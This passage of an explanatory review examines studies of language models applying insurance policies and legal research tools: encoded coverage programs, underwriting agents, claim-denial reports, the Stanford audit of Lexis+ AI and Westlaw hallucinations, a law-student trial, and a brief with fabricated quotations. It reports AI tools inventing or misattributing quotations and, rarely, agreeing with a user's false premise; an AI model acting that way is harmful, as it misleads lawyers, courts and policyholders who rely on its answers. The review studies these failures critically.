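The other question that most models got wrong is about a customer who was hospitalized after punching their own face to impress friends. The reference answer is "no", because the injury wasn't accidental. That is debatable, since the customer meant to throw the punch but may not have meant to cause an injury that needed hospital treatment. With only nine questions, one disputed answer changes a score by 11 points. Five models got the same score in all ten runs of the questions. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but they add no evidence about how it would handle other claims.

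The scores for unguided programs are probably too high. When code wouldn't run, an insurer would have got an error message, but the researchers read the code and worked out by hand what it would have concluded. GPT-4o averaged 60% under this procedure, compared with 27% in the 2024 experiment, where the team ran the code as written.

The perfect guided scores have a different limitation. The test claims had already been translated into Prolog, so the models had to encode only the policy. Someone else had decided how to record the reason for the customer's hospital stay after the punch, which was the judgment most models had got wrong. The guided results therefore show that three models could reliably encode a short policy once an expert had chosen the relevant facts, but not that programs are better than direct answers at handling a claim from start to finish.

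### Infertility cover in a student health plan

A harder test came from Stanford University's student health plan, which experts at the university's CodeX centre had already encoded as a working program called the Insurance Analyst. Kant and colleagues removed two of its coverages, for assisted reproduction and for infertility treatment, and had models rewrite them. The prompt contained the policy text, the list of claim facts, and descriptions of helper rules elsewhere in the program. Each model wrote five versions of each coverage, which the team tested on 20 claims from the project's public repository:

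| Model | Assisted reproduction | Infertility treatment |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 47% |
| o3-mini | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 37% |

GPT-4o and o3-mini had encoded the hospital policy perfectly, so success on a short policy was a poor guide to a longer one.

Part of the assisted reproduction cover depends on a blood test for follicle-stimulating hormone, which indicates how well the ovaries will respond to treatment. Women aged 39 and over need a test from the past six months. To use her own eggs, a woman under 40 needs a level below 19 in her latest test, while a woman aged 40 or over needs a level below 19 in all her tests. One of GPT-4o's programs included the stricter rule from age 40 but left out the six-month requirement. It would approve a 42-year-old woman whose last test was a year ago if she met the other conditions.

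A program by o3-mini applied an exception for women with premature ovarian failure to every woman of 40 or over. It also called a helper rule by the wrong name, and DeepSeek-R1 left a bracket open. A repair loop could easily have fixed the name and the bracket, but the missing test date and the overbroad exception are silent errors. Kant and colleagues propose automatic repair as future work but didn't use it.

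They also didn't ask the models to judge the 20 claims directly, so we can't tell whether the programs improved on plain reading. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and GPT-6's first drafts of tax programs suggest that current models would make far fewer of these mistakes.

An insurer would still have to turn each claim file into the facts that the program needs. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, tested this extraction on invented workers' compensation files containing medical notes, phone transcripts and adjusters' reports. The model had to cite evidence for each field and could answer "unknown" where the documents were inconclusive. Two clinicians rated the results at 4 out of 5 or better in every category. But many of the 14 fields are broad assessments, such as the severity of an injury or the risk of a lawsuit.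 A coverage program may depend on whether a blood test took place 180 or 190 days ago, so the ratings are only weak evidence that a model could supply the facts such a program needs.

### Medicare rules as smart contracts

Kang, Van Woensel and Seneviratne (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance*, gave models the harder task of writing smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Nobody can modify a smart contract after publication. This protects patients from an insurer quietly changing the terms, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake.

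The researchers took three coverage rules from the official booklet of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Five models available in November 2023 summarised each rule, wrote it as code and wrote tests for the code. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, produced code that compiled and ran for all three rules.

The hardest rule concerns drugs for transplant patients. One part of Medicare must have helped pay for the transplant, and the patient must have a second part when receiving the drugs. If the second part doesn't cover them, the separate drug plan does. For patients who have Medicare only because of kidney failure, coverage ends 36 months after the transplant, although a special benefit may then be available. GPT-4 Turbo's contract left out the requirement for the second part, the alternative drug plan and the 36-month limit. It listed most of the relevant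 facts as data fields but never used them in a decision.

Kang and colleagues also count the contract's reference to coinsurance as an invention. That seems harsh, because the rule requires patients to pay 20% of the approved amount, which is what coinsurance usually means.

The generated contract got even a simple rule wrong. Medicare covers certain injections for a woman whose bone fracture was due to osteoporosis after menopause. The contract checked that the patient had a fracture and that something about her was related to osteoporosis, but not that the disease had caused the fracture. It could therefore approve a woman with osteoporosis who broke her leg in a car crash.

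The model's own tests would have been a poor safeguard. They mostly covered conditions that the text stated explicitly, and those for the transplant rule omitted several conditions and didn't run. Newer models would do better on all three rules.

### Coverage rules for medical procedures

American doctors and insurers identify medical procedures by standard codes, and an insurer has to know which codes each of its plans covers. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) combines retrieval with program execution for this task. The system gives a human reviewer the rule that applies to a code and the plan text it is based on, and the reviewer decides. Hassanzadeh works at Optum AI, part of the group that owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

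Similarity search is a poor fit here. A code for starting a patient on an insulin pump resembles passages about diabetes education and nutrition, but the governing rule is more likely to be a short paragraph on durable medical equipment. The researchers therefore trained a model to recognise the passages that decide coverage. About 20 certified coding experts had marked those passages for each code in 172 plan documents, producing 1.84 million labelled pairs of codes and passages. The rest of the system works in four steps:

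1. **Retrieve.** The trained model scores every relevant subsection of a plan, usually fewer than 60, and keeps at most five on covered services and five on exclusions.
2. **Describe the procedure.** GPT-4.1 lists true-or-false properties of each code, such as whether it involves surgery or maternity care. The system can reuse this list for other plans.
3. **Write the rules.** GPT-4.1 turns each subsection into rules about those properties. A rule for virtual care, for instance, requires a live audio and video appointment with a patient at home.
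4. **Run them.** An ordinary rule engine finds the rule that matches the code, without calling a language model.

The test covered 814 codes in each of seven plans that the team had not used in training, or 5,698 decisions. The team compared the results with decisions by people:

| Method | Text supplied | Accuracy | F1 | Reported cost for 11,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct | Whole plan | 82% | 0.89 | $38,720 |
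| GPT-4.1, direct | Retrieved passages | 92% | 0.95 | $9,680 |
| o3, direct | Retrieved passages | 94% | 0.96 | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini, direct | Retrieved passages | 94% | 0.96 | $4,840 |
| Rules | Retrieved passages | 87% | 0.93 | $22, plus $2,680 for training |

The paper's summary reports a 44% reduction in inference cost and a 4.5% improvement in F1. The F1 improvement is relative to GPT-4.1 reading the whole plan (0.93 against 0.89). The paper doesn't say what the cost reduction is measured against. It matches the difference between the rules, at $2,702 including training, and GPT-5-mini with retrieved passages, at $4,840, but GPT-5-mini had the higher F1. The two figures are misleading together because the rules don't achieve both improvements over any single alternative in the table.

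The cost figures are doubtful. GPT-5-mini needs the same trained retriever, so the $2,680 should be counted for both methods, which would raise the saving to 64%. The $2,680 covers 48 hours on eight graphics processors but not the work of the 20 experts. A more serious problem is that $4,840 for 11,000 codes is 44 cents per code, enough to buy about 1.8 million tokens of input at the paper's stated price. Ten retrieved passages contain about 15,000 tokens at most, so the input for all 11,000 codes would cost no more than roughly $42 for one plan. Unless the team ran each code many times or the model wrote very long answers, the rules save much less than the figure in the table, and they may not repay their training cost for years.

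The accuracy figures also don't show how well the rules detect exclusions. For the first plan, the rules scored 81% accuracy and an F1 of 0.90. If F1 treats "covered" as the label of interest, as is usual, the rules correctly marked at most a few percent of codes as "not covered". A program that approved every code would have done about as well on that plan, or better. The paper reports only the combined scores, without the breakdown of wrongful approvals and refusals needed to check this.

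The clearest finding is that GPT-4.1 was right 10 percentage points more often with a few well-chosen passages than with the whole plan. Hiray and colleagues saw a slight loss when they replaced whole credit card agreements with excerpts, and the expert-trained retriever may explain the difference. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the rules were still 85% accurate with an untrained version of the retriever, only two points less than with the trained one.

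In about three-quarters of the rules' mistakes, a rule fired but encoded the wrong logic, usually because GPT-4.1 had overlooked a relevant property in a long list. These silent errors affected roughly 10% of all codes. In the remaining mistakes, roughly 3% of all codes, no rule covered the case properly and none fired. The system could easily send these unmatched codes to a person, but a reviewer can find the silent errors only by reading the plan.

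All of this assumes that the procedure code is right. Someone first has to choose the code from the medical record, and a wrong code leads to the wrong rule however good the retrieval is. Pokharel and colleagues started from codes that were already assigned, so their results don't show whether retrieval helps with medical coding.

### Underwriting with missing information

Insurers also apply written rules when they decide whom to insure. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on this task in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, using 635 invented applications from small businesses. A language model wrote a 143-page guidebook of underwriting rules, and students reviewed the applications and the expected decisions. The expected decision for each application was to accept it, reject it or refer it to a person.

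In a typical case, a shop leases 12,000 square feet and sells groceries in the front half. Under the guidebook, a grocery business is eligible only if the grocery area is smaller than 5,000 square feet. The model has to calculate that groceries take up 6,000 square feet and reject the application.

The researchers compared three systems. The single model received the application with fixed text from the guidebook. Simple retrieval replaced that text with the passages most similar to the business description. The multi-agent system split the work among three model instances, which made an initial decision, looked for missing information, and combined facts that were spread across the file. It could search the guidebook again and look up outside data about the business. With GPT-5.2, the shares of correct decisions were:

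| Type of application | Single model | Simple retrieval | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| States one clear violation | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires several facts to be combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that outside data supply | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Lacks a fact that no source supplies | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| **All 635** | **77.6%** | **76.9%** | **86.5%** |

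Simple retrieval made almost no difference overall. The single model already had some guidebook text, so this shows only that choosing passages by similarity was no better than a fixed selection, not that the guidebook was useless. Searching for passages similar to "neighbourhood grocery and café" is an unreliable way to find a general rule about shared buildings.

The multi-agent system got 56 more applications right than the single model. About 35 of these lacked a decisive fact that no source could supply, so the correct decision was to refer them. As with the refusal checks in the tax experiments, most of the improvement came from withholding a verdict. The system did slightly worse than the single model on clear violations, so the extra steps seem worthwhile mainly for difficult files.

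No ablation separates the effects of the extra searches, the outside data and the additional checks. The outside data may matter less than expected, because the single model was right 80% of the time on applications where it couldn't see the missing fact. The test set seems to contain no applications of that type that should be accepted, so a model could do well by never accepting an incomplete application. Real applicants with incomplete forms are often good customers, and a system tuned on this test might turn many of them away.

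### Citations from the wrong insurer

Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, built a system that helps hospitals anticipate which of their bills an insurer will refuse or pay only in part. A conventional statistical model, trained on about 79,000 synthetic claims, estimates the probability of denial. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, then writes a report that explains the risk, cites policy passages found by hybrid search and recommends what to do.

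The team ran the system on 100 high-risk claims. Of the 216 policy citations in the reports, 214 pointed to passages that the search had returned, which is good evidence that the model wasn't inventing documents. The check didn't cover whether the passages applied to the claim or supported the sentences that cited them.

In the paper's main example, a claim to a fictional insurer called Harvest Grove involves a knee replacement and a costly biologic drug. Asked about the insurer's own policy, the system cites rules on approving such drugs from a document that covers three other insurers. It then recommends sending Harvest Grove a committee approval letter to satisfy those rules. The system discloses that it found no Harvest Grove rule on prior authorisation, but it doesn't warn that the drug rules belong to other companies. Every citation passes the check because each passage exists and the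 search returned it. The advice is misgrounded by Magesh and colleagues' definitions. A filter on the insurer's name would have prevented the mistake, or at least exposed the gap.

The report also estimates that cutting the processing time from 55 days to a typical length would reduce the risk of denial from 79.8% to 7.2%. But the program that generated the invented claims made processing times depend partly on denial rates, so a long delay may reflect a high risk of denial rather than cause it. The report also recommends seeking prior authorisation, even though it estimates that obtaining it would raise the risk to 94.3%.

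Campos and colleagues compared two versions of a system, both of which used retrieval. The versions differed only in a privacy check, which removed names and claim numbers from the finished reports. The experiment therefore can't show whether access to the policies made the reports more accurate.

### Learning from past decisions

Retrieval needs a collection of documents to search, and much of the material on American health insurance is scattered. Gartner's *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) brings together 8,311 documents, including federal and state law, official guidance, medical guidelines and summaries of appeals. Each document is labelled, so a search can exclude whole categories before ranking the rest. For example, a search about New York's Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, can exclude Ohio law. This is a simple way to solve part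 of the problem de Martim describes, in which a search returns genuine law that doesn't govern the case.

The collection's main gap is commercial insurance contracts and the medical policies that insurers apply with them, which Gartner lists among the missing material. These texts matter most for a private claim. A system that relied on this collection could explain a patient's legal rights but couldn't look up the terms of the patient's own plan.

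Gartner used part of the collection to test whether models could predict the result of an appeal to an independent reviewer. The input was a short description of the case, without the reviewer's findings or any policy text. Three small models trained on past appeals were right 71–74% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which received two examples but no such training, scored 53%, the same as always predicting that the denial would stand.

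The trained models probably learned which kinds of denial are often overturned on appeal. In California, for example, more than 80% of appeals over the hepatitis C drug Harvoni succeed. Predicting outcomes this way could help a patient decide whether an appeal is worth the effort, but it doesn't establish whether a plan covers a treatment. Gartner warns against treating a likely outcome as the right one.

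The same caution applies to training a model on an insurer's own decisions. Reviewers had fully or partly overturned about 45% of the denials in Gartner's test set. Appealed denials like these are not typical, since patients with weak cases often don't appeal. Even so, a model that learned to reproduce them would repeat many decisions that reviewers later overturned.

Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on a narrower task. The model reads the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault in a vehicle warranty claim, then writes the repair. The training data came from about two million past claims, each with a technician's notes on all three. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This takes little enough computing power that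 a company can train the model on its own computers and keep customers' data there.

The trained model's output was nearly identical to the recorded repair in about 80% of the cases evaluated. It did much better than models given only instructions, including the same 8-billion-parameter model without the training. Many of the notes use workshop shorthand, such as "r&r" for removing and replacing a part, and the training evidently taught the model this vocabulary and the expected format.

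The model doesn't determine whether the warranty covers the repair, and its input doesn't include the warranty's terms. The score measures agreement with the technician, so an unnecessary repair counts as correct if technicians usually record it. Mo and colleagues also didn't train the model to detect that a contract had expired or excluded the broken part. A model trained to make coverage decisions would need new training examples whenever the terms changed, unlike a retrieval system.

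The two methods could be combined, with a trained model turning a technician's notes into standard entries and a retrieval system finding the clause that governs them. Richardson and colleagues suggest a similar division of work for underwriting, although in their preliminary trials trained models did not clearly outperform untrained ones.

Only three of these studies, those on warranty claims, coverage of procedure codes and appeals, compared a model's or system's output with existing records of real decisions or repairs. Such comparisons can't show what would happen if an insurer used the system on live claims. Adjusters might accept a wrong suggestion because it looks plausible, or spend longer checking it than they would have spent deciding. None of the studies ran a field evaluation, which would have to count wrongful refusals and payments, successful appeals and staff time, with and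 without the system.

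## An audit of commercial legal tools and a trial with law students

Most of the systems described so far are research prototypes, whose builders can switch off the search or swap the model to see what changes. A law firm that subscribes to a commercial tool can't do either and sees only an answer and some links, so an outsider has to test the product as a whole.

In late 2023 and early 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), released tools that combine a language model with a search of their databases. They advertised retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, whose definitions of grounded and misgrounded answers appear in the first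 section, found no clear evidence for these claims and tested the products themselves.

### 202 questions for three products

The researchers registered their questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running all but one of them, so they couldn't later select the ones that the tools got wrong. There were four types:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
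| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a particular 1994 case? |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only about 90,000 practice documents written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching any documents.

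People marked every answer. One inaccurate statement made an answer incorrect, but an accurate answer to only part of the question counted as correct. The markers then checked whether each correct answer was grounded, meaning that the cited sources supported it. Only answers that were both correct and grounded counted as "accurate". A fourth marker, who had not seen the original marks, reassessed 48 answers and agreed with the original marks on 85.4% of them, so small differences between the products mean little.

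| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, which makes it appear as reliable as Lexis+ AI. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or cited the wrong source.

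Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to include a false statement. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same number of errors per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%. On this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

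GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three retrieval tools hallucinated less often, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing, while the commercial tools could decline to answer. When they counted only direct responses, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so part of the apparent benefit of those two products came from answering less often.

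### A real case and the wrong speaker

According to one Westlaw answer, a court had recognised participants' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created in Second Life, an online virtual world. The answer cited *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a real decision from 2007. The decision contains almost the same words, but the court was only recounting an announcement by Linden, the company that ran Second Life and the defendant in the case.

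The search found a real case on the right subject and the relevant passage, but the model attributed the defendant's statement to the court, so this was a reasoning error. A lawyer who followed the link and searched for the phrase would find it, and would have to read the sentence around it to notice the mistake.

Another example combines all the main kinds of failure. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by Judge Brinkema, probably because the plaintiff was called Luther and the short text contained the word "judge" nine times. The model attributed the order to Wilgarten, although its own summary suggested, also wrongly, that a Judge Ellis had made the decision. An exact search of the judge-name field would have found nothing, and the tool could have reported that.

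Magesh and colleagues traced the other hallucinations by comparing each answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved. An answer could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause, as a share of each tool's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't legally apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
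| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In the retrieval formula, Lexis+ AI lost more answers through *r*, the chance of finding the governing rule, and Westlaw lost more through *a*, the accuracy when the rule is present. Applying these shares to the overall rates gives roughly 41 reasoning errors and 13 search failures for Westlaw, and roughly 10 reasoning errors and 16 search failures for Lexis+ AI. The search failures are almost equal, so a better search engine would have done little to close the gap between the tools. The split between search and reasoning errors is approximate because the tools list the documents they retrieved but don't show which passages the model received.

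Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's mistake, was rare, although LLRX calls it one of the most dangerous patterns. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions. This evidence is thin because there were only 22 such questions, and the lenient marking rule counted a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned finding no relevant sources.

One of Westlaw's faults may have come from a safeguard. In many answers, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, it kept the outdated rule but omitted the citation that would have alerted a lawyer.

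### The dispute over the first version

The first version of the audit, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which has no general collection of case law to search. The company granted access after the first results appeared, and the researchers published an updated version on 30 May. AI-Assisted Research gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often. *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports a hallucination rate of over 34% for AI-Assisted Research, slightly above the 33% in the 2025 journal article.

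Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. It didn't publish those tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they used easier questions, a narrower definition or a better version of the product.

LexisNexis released a second-generation tool after the researchers had finished testing the first. The company said it promised "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. If this means only that each link leads to a real document, the *Bragg* answer would meet the promise.

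Another objection is that the questions were harder than a lawyer's usual ones. Magesh and colleagues agree that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They chose the kind of questions that send lawyers to a research service, to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising suggested. A failure rate of one in six shows that it had not. Only the companies know what their customers normally ask, so only they could calculate an everyday rate.

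The advertising has since become more cautious. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes how Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving hallucinations, compared vendors' past and present claims. He concludes that most of the vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. In *Beyond Chatbots*, Thomson Reuters now says that its product "reduces hallucination risk".

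### Later tests of newer products

The products from the audit are now old, and the rates from 2024 don't apply to the newer ones. LexisNexis released an assistant called Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of its CoCounsel assistant that August. By early 2026, Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) was advertising "agentic" research, in which the software plans and carries out a series of steps.

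Buyers also cannot assume that every new release is more reliable. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. The comparison covered general-purpose models, whereas a legal product can add a database and its own checks.

The testing company Vals AI compared three smaller legal products (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) with ChatGPT in July 2025. LLRX reports accuracies of 78–81% for the legal products, 80% for ChatGPT and 69% for lawyers. The result suggests that a specialised legal database added little accuracy on these questions. ChatGPT could search the web, so all four systems used some form of retrieval, and the comparison doesn't show how retrieval itself affected accuracy. Accuracy was 14 points lower on questions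 that required a survey of all fifty states.

Such surveys are the subject of a newer test that includes Westlaw and Lexis. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people collect benefits while starting a business. The reference answers came from a survey that takes US government lawyers over six months to compile. The team compared both companies' survey tools with STARA, a research system that some of the team had helped to develop:

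| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. When asked whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states. For Alaska, it cited real provisions on recovering food stamp debts and on child support, but none of them authorises the deduction. The *Bragg* answer also cited a real source that doesn't support the statement.

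The comparison is not entirely fair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the team had to cut most of the context from its questions. STARA took days to finish, while both companies advertise surveys in minutes. On 24 of the answers, Lexis+ AI's accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when the team asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and half of its answers changed. The law was the same in both modes, so the changes show a brittleness that a customer could easily miss.

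The government's survey also missed some laws. Of 181 "yes" answers from STARA that seemed wrong, 135 turned out to be right, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The team rechecked the commercial tools on only three questions, where the government lawyers had missed seven laws. Westlaw's tool had found five of them, and Lexis+ AI had found three. If those proportions held for all 135 omissions, the corrections would raise Westlaw's accuracy by three or four points and lower Lexis's by about one, leaving both far below STARA's.

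These results cover survey tools, not the chat products from the audit, so they can't show whether Westlaw or Lexis has improved since 2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes this as a general problem because evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks while the products keep changing. Users' accounts are more recent but anecdotal. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that both companies' AI tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle, and pointed to an AI answer about temporary insanity in Missouri as an example.

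### Six assignments with and without AI

Clients depend on what lawyers do with a tool's answers, and an audit of the raw answers can't measure that. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, studied this in a randomised trial in October and early November 2024. Law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, including a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

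The students used one of two AI tools or none. Vincent AI, then owned by the company vLex, is a retrieval tool that ran on GPT-4o and supplied ready-made prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, had no legal database. A computer assigned each student at random to one of three groups, which rotated through the conditions:

| Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
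| A | No AI | Vincent | o1-preview | No AI | Vincent | o1-preview |
| B | o1-preview | No AI | Vincent | o1-preview | No AI | Vincent |
| C | Vincent | o1-preview | No AI | Vincent | o1-preview | No AI |

Each student therefore worked twice under each condition, and every task had a comparison group without AI. A group of unusually able students could still distort the result on one task, but would not favour the same tool on every task.

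The researchers planned for 153 participants. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which describes the preprint, reports that 127 took part. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published article. Clio now sells Vincent but has no obvious reason to misstate this number. The productivity figures also changed between the two versions, so the researchers may have revised the sample.

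Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and overall quality was the average of the five. Students reported how long they took, and productivity was overall quality divided by minutes. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), lists these measures, but it dates from six weeks after the trial ended. Unlike the audit's registration, it can't show that the researchers chose their measures before seeing any results.

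The preprint's results, compared with no AI, were:

| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in four of the six tasks | 8–15% higher | 10–28% higher |
| Time, in five of the six tasks | 14–37% less | 12–28% less |
| Productivity, in five of the six tasks | 38–115% higher | 34–140% higher |

The published article gives productivity gains of 50–130% for the two tools together. The highest figures look too large given the quality and time results, since a 15% rise in quality with a 37% cut in time would raise productivity by only 83%. The researchers may have averaged the students' individual ratios, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finished very quickly. Measured this way, productivity can also rise when the work gets worse. A student who halves the time but drops from a grade of 5 to a 3 counts as 20% more productive. The separate figures for quality and time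 are easier to interpret.

The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. LawNext reports mixed evidence that either tool improved accuracy, except for o1-preview on the complaint, where students had to analyse a single document supplied with the task. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. The trial is good evidence that Vincent made the work faster and more polished, but weak evidence that retrieval made it more accurate.

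### Three, four and eleven hallucinations

The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent, 4 in the work without AI and 11 in the work with o1-preview. The figure for students without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the preprint. Its headline claim that Vincent produced fewer hallucinations "than humans" is based on a difference of one.

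The difference between the two tools is larger but still uncertain. If both were equally likely to lead to a hallucination, and hallucinations occurred independently, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. With 127 students, each condition covered about 254 assignments, so even with o1-preview there were only about four hallucinations per hundred assignments.

The trial can't show how much of the difference is due to retrieval, because Vincent and o1-preview also differ in their underlying model and prompts. Isolating retrieval would have required a group using GPT-4o without a legal database, or o1-preview with one. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. That trial used different tasks,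 so the larger quality gains in the newer one may not come entirely from better tools.

Schwarcz and colleagues report that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the research. Both tools are now two years old, and legal products increasingly combine a reasoning model with retrieval. The researchers expected that combination to work better than either tool, but they didn't test it.

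### Why the audit and the trial seem to disagree

The audit found hallucinations in at least one in six answers from every retrieval product, while the trial found about one hallucination per hundred assignments completed with Vincent. The audit counted errors in raw answers to difficult questions, whereas the trial counted them in work that students had read, edited and chosen to submit.

Suppose each student had put one question to Vincent per assignment, and Vincent had hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI did in the audit. About 43 of the 254 assignments would then have started with a hallucination. The students would have had to remove about 40 of these for only three to remain. Some students probably checked the sources carefully, but students working quickly seem unlikely to have caught more than nine in ten hallucinations.

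The tasks probably explain much of the rest, because drafting a client email from supplied facts gives the tool fewer chances to misstate the law than answering a question about conflicting appeal courts. Vincent, which was not audited, may also have been more reliable than the audited products. The two studies may also have counted hallucinations differently. The audit included any false statement, while the trial graded accuracy separately, so a misread case could have lowered a student's grade without being counted as a hallucination. The trial's figures describe only the finished work, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

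Magesh and colleagues worried that lawyers would have to check every statement and citation by hand, which would cancel out the time saved. In the trial, students using Vincent finished most tasks faster, even counting whatever checking they did. But they estimated their own times, and a mistake could not lose them a client or lead to a court sanction. A practising lawyer might reasonably spend longer checking and so save less time.

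In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), Schwarcz argues that the right test is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. I agree for a law firm deciding whether to buy a tool for people who will review its output, though the firm still needs something like the audit to know which answers to check most carefully. The audit is also the better guide for a tenant or policyholder without a lawyer, who may have neither access to the cited cases nor the training to recognize when one doesn't support the tool's answer.

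## Errors recorded in court filings

Lawyers miss some AI mistakes in their filings, and judges may describe these in published decisions. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described in detail one involving a commercial research product. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug trafficking, and the trial court counted a leadership role against him at sentencing. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed on that point.

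Howe's main brief, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) dates to 21 October 2025, arrived with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw. The file's metadata also gave "CoCounsel" as the author, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026). The judges then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them:

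| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines | Mere presence or knowledge doesn't make someone a participant | No such words |
| *Washington* (2013) | The court reversed a similar increase, because "simply facilitating the offense" isn't enough | No such words, and the court had upheld the increase |
| *Anthony* (2002) | The court removed an increase because the defendant had directed and supervised nobody | No such words. The court removed it over a counting method, and the defendant had admitted directing and supervising |

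All three sources are genuine. The judges looked for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so Howe hadn't attached the wrong citation to a real quotation. Every error favoured his client, and the court in *Washington* had ruled the other way. Magesh and colleagues would call these statements misgrounded.

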